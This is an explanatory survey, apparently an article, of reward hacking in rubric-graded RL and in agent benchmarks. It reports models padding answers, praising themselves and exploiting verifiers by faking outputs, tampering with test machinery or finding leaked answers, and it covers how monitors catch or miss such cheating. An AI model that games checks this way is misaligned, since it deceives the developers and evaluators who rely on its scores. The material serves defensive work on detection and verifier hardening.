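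A deletion test gives more direct evidence that judges give credit for missing content. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a particular criterion and had GPT-5.5 remove everything that satisfied it, leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of these responses, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead removed generic statements and kept the required content, the two judges credited 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. The newer judge was more sensitive to the deletion of required content, but it still credited most of the responses that lacked it.

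In one of their examples, a patient with a stent asks how often to go for check-ups and whether this depends on the region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentions that regional guidelines differ, but the judge counts this as asking. A model can easily learn to produce such general remarks, since they fit almost any question.

Models also exploit some wrongly rewarded features sooner than others. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to a judge's score, such as a bonus for particular words or for self-praise, and trained Qwen3-4B on the biased score. In six of eight combinations of bias and dataset, the biased score rose while the unbiased score stalled or fell. On an instruction-following dataset, the model began exploiting the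 bonus for particular words at about step 116, but the bonus for self-praise only at about step 478. Early in training, the words appeared slightly more often in good responses than in bad ones, while self-praise appeared more often in bad ones. Ordinary learning therefore probably made the words more common before the model learned to exploit the bonus for them, which resembles the leakage in Moya's analysis.

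Self-praise also appears without anyone planting a bias. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) compares models trained with different rubric rewards. On 541 instruction-following prompts, one of these models ended 133 responses with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of those endings claimed that the response complied with the instructions. The original model ended 10 responses this way, and 1 of them claimed compliance. The extra text also broke some of the instructions, such as rules about capital letters.

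### A stopping signal that needs no panel

Checking every criterion with three frontier models is expensive. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also proposes a signal that comes from the trained model alone, called the self-internalisation gap. The researchers show the current model the rubric and have it write ten responses to each question. They then calculate how probable the model finds each response with the rubric in view and without it. The gap is the average difference in log-probability per token (a word or part of a word):

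$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{response} \mid \text{question, rubric})\big]$$

It is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the model's ordinary responses come to resemble those it writes when it can see the criteria.

In each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The weak judge's own score gave no reason to stop training, since it peaked at or near the end. Moya and colleagues proved that a record of verdicts can't reveal false passes, but that limit doesn't apply to the gap because it also uses the model's own reading of the rubric.

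That reading is quite good even before training. When the original model could see the medical rubrics, the panel gave its responses 75%, about twice the highest score that any stage of the weak-judge medical run reached without seeing them. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), a version of the model that sees the rubric acts as a teacher, and a version that doesn't see it learns to imitate the teacher. The trained model satisfied rubrics about as well as after GRPO with a judge, although GRPO with a stronger judge sometimes gave better results. Training without a judge avoids the judge's mistakes, but the teacher's responses are still written to satisfy the rubric, so the method would presumably inherit the rubric's omissions.

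### How far to trust the panel

Scale AI's researchers describe the panel as a stronger reference, not as ground truth. They checked it against medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as met or not met. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to passes and failures and has a maximum of 100. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

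GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored about 80 in both fields, so it did as well on this test as the models checking it. Some of the 15–28% of new credits that the panel rejected may have been correct, so the study gives stronger evidence that the weak judge was exploitable than that the strong one was. The test also used expert marks on responses from GPT-4 models, not on the unusual responses that training produced.

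The two judges differed by only four to six points on the experts' labels, yet the run using one judge got worse on HealthBench and the run using the other did not. As with the mathematics verifiers, a modest difference on existing responses was a poor guide to the results of training.

The researchers trained each configuration only once, so chance may account for some of the differences between runs. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model is likely to have. Yang, Wang, and Fan and Yoon found evidence of divergence in even smaller models, all from the Qwen family. A more capable model might satisfy more criteria honestly, or find better ways to fool a judge.

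### When the rubric leaves something out

The strong judge kept verifier failures fairly low in medicine, so the final model from that run is a good test of the rubrics themselves. The three panel models compared it with the original Qwen model on 500 questions. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The same models made both comparisons, so a weak judge can't explain the reversal.

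| Average rating without the rubric (1–7) | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

By this measure, the model had hacked its reward even in Laidlaw's lenient sense, because it ended up worse than it began. The self-internalisation gap did not reveal this either, because it kept narrowing until the end of the run as the model came closer to meeting the rubric's criteria.

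The content of the rubrics may explain this. The team sorted 12,956 criteria by what they asked the judge to check. About 90.2% of the total weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting style. Only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or other undesirable content. Over training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Criteria for safety disclaimers had the largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

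Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. A model trained on a list of things to include can score higher by writing more, and the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Responses that met more of the inclusion criteria contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed with the rubric score. The model seems to have made more false claims mainly because it made more claims overall.

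The instructions for judging without a rubric, however, favoured short answers. The judges were told to count false claims and to rank a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. The scale for factual correctness also depended on the number of errors, not their rate. These instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they may have exaggerated the reversal. The researchers checked the panel's criterion verdicts against experts, but they report no such check for its overall preferences.

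A better judge reduced the damage. The overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak judge, but by 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original. Improving the judge further can't be expected to close this gap, because the panel preferred the trained model whenever it used the rubric.

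### Whether the criteria or the addition is at fault

The Scale AI team acknowledges that the evidence on inclusion criteria is correlational. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests a different explanation, that adding up scores across criteria lets a response offset one serious omission with several easy points.

After Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics, one of its HealthBench scores rose and another fell by about half. Coverage, which is graded with the detailed rubric for each question, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. It is graded with physicians' criteria that were not used in training, such as whether the response clearly states that the user needs emergency care. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Two judges with no rubric also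 preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all of them.

The researchers could see this incentive before training began. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it.

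They then kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how they combined them. When they put related criteria into groups that counted only if the response met every criterion in the group, appropriateness after training was 34.9 instead of 26.0. When the judge read the whole list and gave a single score, appropriateness was 36.7. Limiting the length made responses 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1, so length alone didn't cause the low score.

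This is good evidence that addition contributes to the problem. But grouping recovered only about a third of the loss, and no version brought appropriateness back to 54.1. Missing criteria could explain much of the rest. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost. In writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points under ordinary addition, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

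In either case the fault lies in the specification, because even perfect verdicts on separate criteria don't change how a program adds them up. When the judge instead gives a single overall score, it determines how much a serious error counts, so a better judge might compensate for a badly weighted rubric. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results with a single score.

Rubric training can improve quality that the rubric doesn't directly measure. Gunjal and colleagues found gains on multiple-choice science questions, where a longer answer earns nothing extra. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), two judges from different model families scored answers without the training rubric. Both rated every rubric-trained run above a run rewarded only on document-retrieval measures. This suggests that the rubrics helped,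 though the comparison doesn't include the untrained model.

### Criteria that are wrong

A rubric can also contain a false criterion. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents reported no trials of prevention. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, as if the lack of trials proved that the drug could not work. An answer written to exploit this rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that said the documents gave no such probability scored 36.

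The judge applied the rubric as written, so a more faithful judge would not have helped. The attacking model found a dishonest answer that scored at least as well as the honest one on 8% to 26% of 150 such questions, depending on which model wrote the rubric. On 45 harder questions, it never succeeded against rubrics that followed a checked list of permitted and prohibited claims.

The exact rates are uncertain because another model classified which answers were dishonest. On the same 45 rubrics and attacks, changing only that model's configuration produced rates from 33.3% to 75.6%. The attacker also had access to each rubric, while a model in training has to discover the rubric's weaknesses from the rewards.

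### The same omission in benchmarks

HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark based on clinicians' conversations, lowers the scores of long answers. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the adjusted score is $s - c(\ell - 2000)$, where $s$ is the rubric score between 0 and 1, $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters and $c$ is $2.94 \times 10^{-5}$. An answer of 4,400 characters therefore loses about 7 points out of 100.

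Developers have already adapted to the length penalty. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system whose developers told it to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, cutting filler but keeping the details that earn rubric points. Its average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. Shorter answers are probably more convenient for a busy doctor, but a length penalty doesn't ensure that they include the most important advice. In the experiment on appropriateness, shorter answers were hardly better.

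*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) gives a response zero if it contains any safety-critical error. If the false warning about iron tablets counted as one, the long answer in the worked example would score 0 instead of 0.9. This rule stops a model from making up for a dangerous mistake with easy points, but it also makes the judge's accuracy matter more, because a response keeps all its other points if the judge misses its only safety-critical error.

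## How exploitable current benchmarks are

Researchers found the flaws in Gaia2 and the train puzzles one verifier at a time. To estimate how common such flaws are, others have attacked popular benchmarks and counted the tasks that an agent can pass without doing the work.

### How an audit works

The largest audit, in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), covers five collections of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each received the ordinary task instructions plus a request to find a shortcut that would pass the verifier without solving the task. The models couldn't read the verifier's code, so they had to guess what it checked.

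A model told to cheat may still solve the task legitimately, so a judge model read all 4,848 passing attempts and classed 3,632 (75%) as exploits. People then checked the first 49 tasks with at least one attempt classed as an exploit and found no false positives.

The judge is necessary because models differ greatly in how often they follow the request to cheat. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) published the attempts as a dataset. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 1,027 of its 2,462 attempts (42%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 38 of 2,163 (1.8%). Without the judge, the audit would have counted all of these honest solutions as exploits.

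The check found no mistakes in 49 tasks, but the error rate could still be as high as about 6%. The check also didn't cover passes that the judge had labeled honest, so the count leaves out any exploits the judge missed.

Zhong and colleagues found that 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) were exploitable. By their count, exploitable verifiers are about as common in training tasks as in a leading benchmark. SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks that developers can use for training, had 238 exploitable tasks out of 1,376 (17%). Terminal-Bench 2.0, which developers use to rank models, had 13 out of 89 (15%).

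### Two counts of the same tasks

In October 2026, a group with many of the same members reported a much higher count of 409 exploitable tasks, including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*). The table compares their figures with Bercovich's from April and Zhong's from June.

| | April | June | October |
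|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks audited | 1,860 | 1,968 | 1,860 |
| Exploitable tasks | 331 | 323 | 409 |
| In SETA | 241 | 238 | 238 |
| In the other four collections | 90 | 85 | 171 |
| In Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 14 | 13 | 47 |
| Exploit attempts recorded | 3,632 | 3,632 | 3,632 |

The totals differ because some collections share tasks, so the figure of 1,968 includes 108 duplicates. Removing them raises the June rate only from 16% to 17%.

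Zeng and colleagues don't explain the 86 additional exploitable tasks, all of which are outside SETA. In their appendix on the audit, they describe the same three models, the same number of exploits and the same check of 49 tasks.

Overlap between the collections can't account for the jump in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Nearly all of its tasks also appear in the original Terminal-Bench, so the October count of 47 might have included exploits found in the older copies. But the April dataset has only 42 different exploitable tasks across those two collections and a third that overlaps with them. The October total of 409 also exceeds the 395 tasks on which Bercovich and colleagues found any candidate exploit in their first round.

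Even so, the June figure is probably too low. The audit had flagged 28 of 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, but when Zhong and colleagues later had Gemini 3.1 Pro make three more attempts to cheat on each task, at least one attempt passed on 43 of them. A few of the new passes were legitimate solutions, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

Newer models find still more exploits. Zeng and colleagues tested 102 Terminal-Bench tasks with their original verifiers, giving each model three attempts per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated successfully on 37% of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 69% and Claude Opus 5 on 87%. When the models could read the verifier's code, the figures rose to 95%, 98% and 100%. The share of exploitable tasks therefore depends on the model attempting the exploits as well as the benchmark, and a count based on one year's models will probably be too low for the next year's.

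The counts for Terminal-Bench 2.0 also describe an old version. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), version 2.1 revises 28 of the 89 tasks in response to community review.

### One exploit for a whole benchmark

An attacker who can read a benchmark's code may find a flaw in the machinery that all its tasks share. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, a coding agent that searches for such flaws. BenchJack maps how the benchmark produces a score and where the verifier handles anything that the agent under test could have changed. It then looks for known kinds of flaw, partly with programs that scan code for risky patterns. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model in a normal run.

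BenchJack produced a working exploit for each of ten benchmarks in a May 2026 audit. On nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and WebArena, the exploit earned a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. The exploit for AgentBench worked on only part of the benchmark because its tasks are so varied.

BenchJack also listed 219 flaws. The ten exploits are stronger evidence because each one produced a score, whereas the list comes largely from BenchJack's analysis of the code. The number of flaws is also a poor guide to how much a score could rise. Most flaws affect either one task or every task in the benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task can raise the score more than dozens that each affect a single task.

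On Terminal-Bench, BenchJack's exploit worked on almost every task, while agents that couldn't see the verifier found exploits on 15% or 53% of tasks, depending on the counting method. These results are compatible because BenchJack measures what is possible for someone who knows how the scoring works, while a model in a normal run usually has to discover the exploit itself. However, the code of many benchmarks is public, so a model might have seen it in training or be able to look it up.

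Members of the same group had reported a similar project in April 2026. *We Scored 100% on AI Benchmarks Without Solving a Single Problem* (Wang, 2026) describes 45 working exploits in 13 benchmarks. The project's tool detected all 50 problems on a list of known ones, but only after the developers had used that list to improve it, so the result doesn't show how many unknown problems the tool would miss.

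### Four causes

Wang and colleagues sort flaws into eight classes under four broader causes. The table shows which causes made the main exploit possible on each of the ten benchmarks. Some benchmarks appear twice because their exploits relied on two flaws.

| Cause | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Answers left within reach | MLE-bench, WebArena |
| Verifier and agent share a workspace | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
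| Tests cover too little | MLE-bench, WebArena |
| Verifier trusts what the agent supplies | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld, NetArena, AgentBench |

Some benchmarks leave the answers where the agent can find them. WebArena stored the reference answers to all 812 of its tasks on the machine where the agent runs. CAISI found a smaller leak when it ran the hacking puzzles in Cybench. A configuration file accidentally contained a puzzle's secret string, and agents discovered it. Such leaks can occur even in a benchmark written after the model's release, unlike the familiar problem of a model having seen the test in training.

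AI systems that write benchmarks can make the same mistake. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent created benchmarks and a judge model reviewed them. In one case, the judge flagged that supposedly neutral evidence files contained notes that gave away the answers.

In many benchmarks, the verifier runs in the same container the agent worked in, so anything the agent changed may affect the scoring. In 428 of the 3,632 exploits in Terminal Wrench, the agent replaced or altered system programs or standard libraries. Unnecessary permissions, such as full administrator rights or unrestricted internet access, make this problem worse. BenchJack found relatively few flaws in the isolation between agent and verifier, but those flaws tended to expose every task in a benchmark.

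**Tests that cover too little.** The forged SSH key is one example. This is also the most common pattern in Terminal Wrench, where 2,243 exploits (62%) passed the tests with a program that contained no real logic. In one task described by Zeng and colleagues, the agent had to write a script that diagnoses failing disks from their health data, but its script ignored the data and relied on file names such as "healthy_ssd". In another task, the agent had to add a setting to a system service. It added the text as a comment, which has no effect, and passed because the verifier only searched for the text.

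Catching either of these requires a test that checks the behaviour the instruction asks for. Moving the verifier to a separate machine wouldn't help, because the agents didn't tamper with anything.

**A verifier may trust what the agent supplies.** It may read a test log that the agent's code could have written, or paste the agent's text into a judge's prompt without protecting the judge from hidden instructions. It may also run code the agent submitted. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a recurring case where the verifier opens the agent's file in a format that can contain code, and so runs any code the agent put in it.

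One task can have several flaws. In a SETA task, the agent has to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The attackers found three ways to pass, each of which works even if the others are blocked. They faked the software packages, the running process, or the program that reports the resolutions.

### Screening tasks before training

Before paying for a training run, a developer can check whether the tests for each task accept wrong code. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) does this by asking Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches for each task that make the program behave incorrectly but still pass its tests. Rajan applies each patch in the task's container and runs the project's own tests. If at least one patch passes, the task counts as hackable. In later rounds, the model uses the logs of failed attempts to improve its patches.

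In an audit of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 9 proved hackable in the first round and 14 (29%) after two more rounds. Model fees for the audit totaled about $6, whereas Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted $200 to $2,000 for a single task.

Rajan also ran a single round on 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, another collection of coding environments. Of the 16 tasks that gave a usable result, 4 (25%) were hackable. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 52%.

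The SWE-bench figure also calls for caution. All 14 hackable tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so the rate may be different elsewhere. Rajan's criterion for a hackable task also doesn't include a separate check that the patch is wrong, so a passing patch might be correct by accident. On the other hand, Claude Sonnet 4 is an old model, and a stronger one would probably find more exploits.

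Rajan combines the results with other measures to decide which tasks to keep:

$$\text{score} = 0.35\,V + 0.30\,(1-H) + 0.20\,F_1 + 0.15\,D$$

Here $V$ measures how well the tests separate good patches from bad ones, $H$ is the share of deliberately wrong patches that pass, $F_1$ measures how well a judge model agrees with the test results, and $D$ estimates how useful the task's difficulty is for learning. A developer keeps tasks that score above 0.70, repairs those between 0.40 and 0.70, and drops the rest.

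Of the 50 tasks that Rajan scored, 38 were in the "keep" group, so at least 2 of the 14 hackable tasks must be among them. Additive rubrics have the same problem, since a response can make up for a serious error with easy points. Because training can lead a model to use one reachable exploit habitually, a developer would do better to repair or drop every task with a known exploit, whatever its other scores.

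### SWE-bench Verified

All four causes appear in SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely cited coding benchmarks, even though 93 Python developers reviewed the tasks by hand for its release.

The best-known flaw was that the agent's copy of each project contained later changes, so the agent could look up the fix. IQuest-Coder-V1's developers claimed a score of 81.4%, but other researchers found that the model had searched the project's history for the answer in 24.4% of its attempts. According to Wang, the corrected score was 76.2%.

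With one attempt per task, 24.4% would be 122 of the 500 tasks, but the score fell by only 26 tasks. The corrected score presumably came from a new run without the later history, in which the model solved most of those tasks legitimately. An exploit can therefore inflate a model's score by much less than its frequency of use suggests.

CAISI looked for the same behaviour in its own logs and found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes viewed later changes to a project but never the fix. CAISI notes in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that SWE-bench publishes logs of the attempts behind its leaderboard. Once people knew about the flaw, they could use those logs to check which scores it had affected.

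The scoring process is also weak because the benchmark restores the original test files before running them but leaves other files that the agent has added. Some of these can change how the tests report their results, and the verifier accepts those reports without checking them. BenchJack used this gap to pass nearly every task.

Weak tests may also be raising models' scores. Rajan compared 134 models' results on the 14 hackable tasks with their results on the other 35 in the sample, adjusting for human ratings of difficulty. On average, the models' success rate was 14 points higher on the hackable tasks, and 123 of the 134 models did better on them.

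Rajan gives a confidence interval of 11.8 to 16.5 points, which probably understates the uncertainty because all 134 comparisons use the same 49 tasks and so aren't independent. For a single model that solves half of the tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 16 points. If the 14 hackable tasks were easier in a way the human ratings didn't reflect, nearly every model would do better on them without cheating.

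OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Research & Development World writes that OpenAI's audit had found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined. OpenAI audited only a sample, so the rate for the whole benchmark may differ.

Later papers also differ on what was wrong with the tests. Wang and colleagues write that incorrect solutions could pass them. Rajan describes the 59.4% as a share of tasks that models had failed, in which case the tests are more likely to have rejected correct solutions. If Rajan is right, the audit mainly found a lack of completeness, while BenchJack and Rajan's own audit found a lack of soundness.

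False rejections are particularly harmful to a benchmark that models have nearly mastered. Once the best models solve almost all the tasks with fair tests, most of their remaining failures come from tasks whose tests reject correct solutions. Further gains then depend largely on guessing what a flawed test requires or remembering the original fix.

Some evidence suggests that models remember these projects. Rajan cites a study in which leading models were given only the text of a bug report and had to name the file that contained the bug. They were right 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks and 53% on other projects. A better verifier wouldn't help with this, because a remembered fix is still correct.

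### Reviewing transcripts for cheating

An evaluator who can't rule out exploits in advance can look for them afterwards. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how the agency searched its old evaluation logs for cheating. Several reviewer models read each transcript, along with a rubric of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, the original score and the intended solution. For each suspected case, a reviewer gave a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

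CAISI began with reviewers that flagged too much, because it is easier to discard false alarms than to find missed cases. The reviewers had trouble telling from the transcript alone whether an attempt had succeeded, so CAISI told them. They also mistook legitimate solutions to hacking puzzles for cheating until CAISI supplied the official solutions. Clearer rules for the agents also reduced false alarms.

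The review found that cheating produced a successful solution in 0.3% of the logs for Cybench, about 0.3% for SWE-bench Verified and 4.8% for CVE-Bench. CAISI describes these rates as lower bounds. The rates are far below the audit figures, partly because nobody had told these models to cheat. They also come from models released in 2025 or earlier.

Exploits are much harder to catch when the evaluator can't see the model's reasoning. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious each attempt in Terminal Wrench looked. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of exploits when it saw the full transcript, 62% when the researchers rewrote the reasoning to remove any mention of cheating, and 44% when they left only the commands and their outputs.

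Even at the best of these rates, most flags would be false alarms if cheating were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 attempts are exploits. At this threshold, the judge would catch 82 of them but also flag 495 honest attempts, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. If the judge saw only commands and outputs, about one in twelve would be correct. The agents in this experiment had been asked to cheat, so their reasoning may have been more open about cheating than a model's usually would be.

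A transcript may also not show whether an exploit earned the score. An agent might tamper with a file that the verifier never reads, or cheat and also solve the task. *BenchShield* found that, for almost all exploit attempts, ordinary records are not enough to link the exploit to the score. To establish that link, an evaluator must also record what happens inside the verifier while it computes the score.

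### Finding the exploit in a long transcript

In October 2026, Meta released HackBench, which tests whether a model can find the exact commands that an agent used to cheat. Li and colleagues built it from 169 transcripts of agents doing AI research. In 41 of them, the agent had cheated of its own accord. For the other 128, the researchers inserted exploit commands into honest transcripts and changed the later outputs to match. The transcripts have 264 commands on average, and the median number of exploit commands is one.

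The main measure is F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged commands that really were exploits, with recall $R$, the share of exploit commands that the model flagged:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Claude Opus 5 scored 64.88 on HackBench and Meta's Muse Wonder scored 61.47, according to the Chinese news report *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026). A model with 65% precision and 65% recall would score 65. The other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, all scored below 53. Some found a fair share of the exploits but flagged many ordinary commands, while others raised few false alarms but missed many exploits.

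These scores are not directly comparable with the Terminal Wrench results, because finding the right command is harder than noticing something suspicious in a transcript. Most of the exploits are also artificial, and an inserted command may be easier or harder to spot than one from a real attempt.

A developer who only wants to exclude suspicious attempts from training may not need to know the exact command. But people still have to confirm what the reviewer models flag, and the median HackBench transcript is more than a million characters long. If a model flags the wrong command, a person may have to read much of the transcript to find out whether the agent cheated.

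## How to build and repair a robust verifier

Reading transcripts takes a lot of work and still misses some cheating, so developers would rather have a verifier that gives exploits no reward. They can prevent many exploits when they design a task. For the rest, they can attack the finished verifier, fix the flaws they find, and attack it again.

### Design choices and the failures they prevent

A verifier should score what the agent produced, not what the agent says it produced. For a flight booking, that means checking the database, but documents are harder to verify. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scale AI task in which an agent turns a messy dataset into a spreadsheet, a report and a set of slides. Most of the reward came from matching expected files, so an agent could score well by reproducing the expected figures without cleaning any data. The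 same figures also earned credit in all three documents. Scale AI now recomputes the results from the submitted work, merges the repeated criteria, and uses the expected files only as a secondary check.

A judge model needs to see all of the work it scores. Scale AI's judge gave a perfect financial memo only 0.5 because the software that extracted the memo's text had left out the charts. Once a vision model read the charts as well, the memo scored 0.98.

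Scoring should happen in a fresh container that the agent has never touched, so that nothing the agent did to the shell, the Python interpreter or the other programs the tests rely on can affect the verifier. Restoring the test files before scoring, as SWE-bench Verified does, doesn't protect those programs. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes keeping scoring scripts in the agent's workspace as common practice.

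The agent's work still has to reach the fresh container, and other files may come with it. Zeng and colleagues call the list of files to copy the output specification and treat it as part of the defence. If the list includes a whole project folder, the agent's own tests may replace the real ones. Listing only the file that the agent had to change keeps those tests out.

The developer also has to keep the agent from finding the answer. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.8-27B make 60 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. With the default settings, the model cheated in 19 attempts, mostly by finding the fix in the project's later history. When the researchers deleted that history and blocked the network, they found no cheating, and the pass rate fell from 65% to 50%.

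Leaks can also come from the verifier's own messages. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which draws lessons from many training environments, lists 60 environments whose feedback, metadata or errors exposed the reference answer, the rubric or the names of hidden tests. The fix was to report only whether an attempt was correct, its score and some counts.

Some tests should use values the agent never sees. CAISI suggests hidden unit tests whose values differ from those in the visible tests, which could catch a program that only stores the expected answers. But hidden tests help only if they check the behavior the task requires. In one training task that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent must repair a function that inverts every pixel of a black-and-white image. The only test that decides the reward calls the function but ignores the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged got full marks,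 and running the same test on more images wouldn't catch it.

A better test would check a property of every correct answer, here that each output pixel is the opposite of the matching input pixel. The verifier can test a property on random inputs without storing any answers, so the agent has none to copy or memorise. The renamed train puzzles work similarly, because a real rule still works when the names change.

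Developers should also test a verifier on work they know is wrong. Shi and colleagues had coding models write 603 verifiers, all of which gave the reference answers full marks. On 38 tasks, the team corrupted the most important number in the document, and none of the 38 verifiers failed the corrupted document. Twenty-five still gave it full marks. The other 13 caught the error but lowered the total score by only 0.4% to 10.7%, because they averaged the error with everything else they checked.

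They recommend a hard gate on the core facts, so that a wrong headline figure fails the whole document, and partial credit for the remaining items, so that the model has something to learn from. But a gate can easily be too strict. In one task in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the agent must schedule a meeting. An agent that schedules it with a small difference in format or timing scores zero, the same as an agent that never tried.

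CAISI advises evaluators to state in the instructions every rule they intend to enforce and no others, because an agent that obeys an unenforced rule may score worse than one that ignores it. If violations are rare, people can find and discard those attempts afterwards, but if they are common, a judge model can look for them during scoring and fail the attempts automatically.

These choices make the verifier for the SSH key task short. It copies only the two key files into a fresh container, uses a standard command to derive the public key from the private one without a password, and compares the result with the public file. Random words and password-protected keys both fail. The developer removes the permission test unless the instruction is changed to specify permissions. One loophole remains, because a model might output a key pair memorized from public code. That pair would work, but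 strangers would have it too, and the files alone don't show whether a key is new.

### The hacker–fixer loop

Careful design will still miss exploits that nobody thought of. Zhong and colleagues introduced the hacker–fixer loop in June 2026 to search for them automatically, and Zeng and colleagues extended it in October. One language model attacks the verifier, another repairs it, and a third checks that honest work still passes. The October version runs roughly like this:

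```
T = separate(task, reference_solution)
if a solver with the reference solution cannot pass T: exclude the task
good = known legitimate solutions

repeat up to 15 times:
    exploit = attack(T, verifier code visible)     # up to 3 attempts
    if no attack succeeds: stop
    repeat a few times:
        T2 = repair(T, exploit, good, feedback)
        if review(T, T2) approves
           and every solution in good passes T2
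           and a fresh solver passes T2:
               T = T2                              # accept
               add the fresh solution to good
               break
        feedback = reasons for rejection           # roll back to T
return T
```

The first step in separation is to run the reference solution in a disposable container and record which files change. These files, and any others named in the tests, form the first output specification. It is deliberately broad, usually covering the whole working folder, because later repairs can narrow it.

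The attacker can read the verifier's code and the output specification but can't edit them. This read access gives a weak model an advantage that an agent attempting the task normally lacks. A judge model examines each attack that passes the verifier and sets aside any in which the attacker actually did the task.

The fixer then receives the exploit and some legitimate solutions. It may change the verifier, the output specification or the agent's container, but not the instruction. A reviewing model rejects any repair that weakens real checks or changes what counts as success. Next, the loop replays every known good solution, and all of them must pass.

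Even then, a repair might reject a legitimate solution that nobody has tried yet, so a fresh solver attempts the task from the original instruction alone. In a task about an image classifier, one repair passed all 11 replays but rejected the fresh solver's solution, which needed a file that the repair had dropped from the output specification. The fixer restored the file to the specification and kept its new checks.

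A task based on Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, shows why one repair is seldom enough. The agent has to fix a calculation. After separation, the verifier still copied the whole project folder, so the attacker could replace the real tests with its own. The fixer limited the copy to the one file the agent needed to change and added new tests. But those tests had to run the submitted file, and the attacker's code disabled the library function that compares results. The fixer wrote its own comparison function, the attacker overwrote that too, and the fixer moved the comparisons directly into the tests. The attacker later made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests and ended the program early, and each attack led to another repair. Claude Opus 5 read the final verifier's code but failed to exploit it in three attempts.

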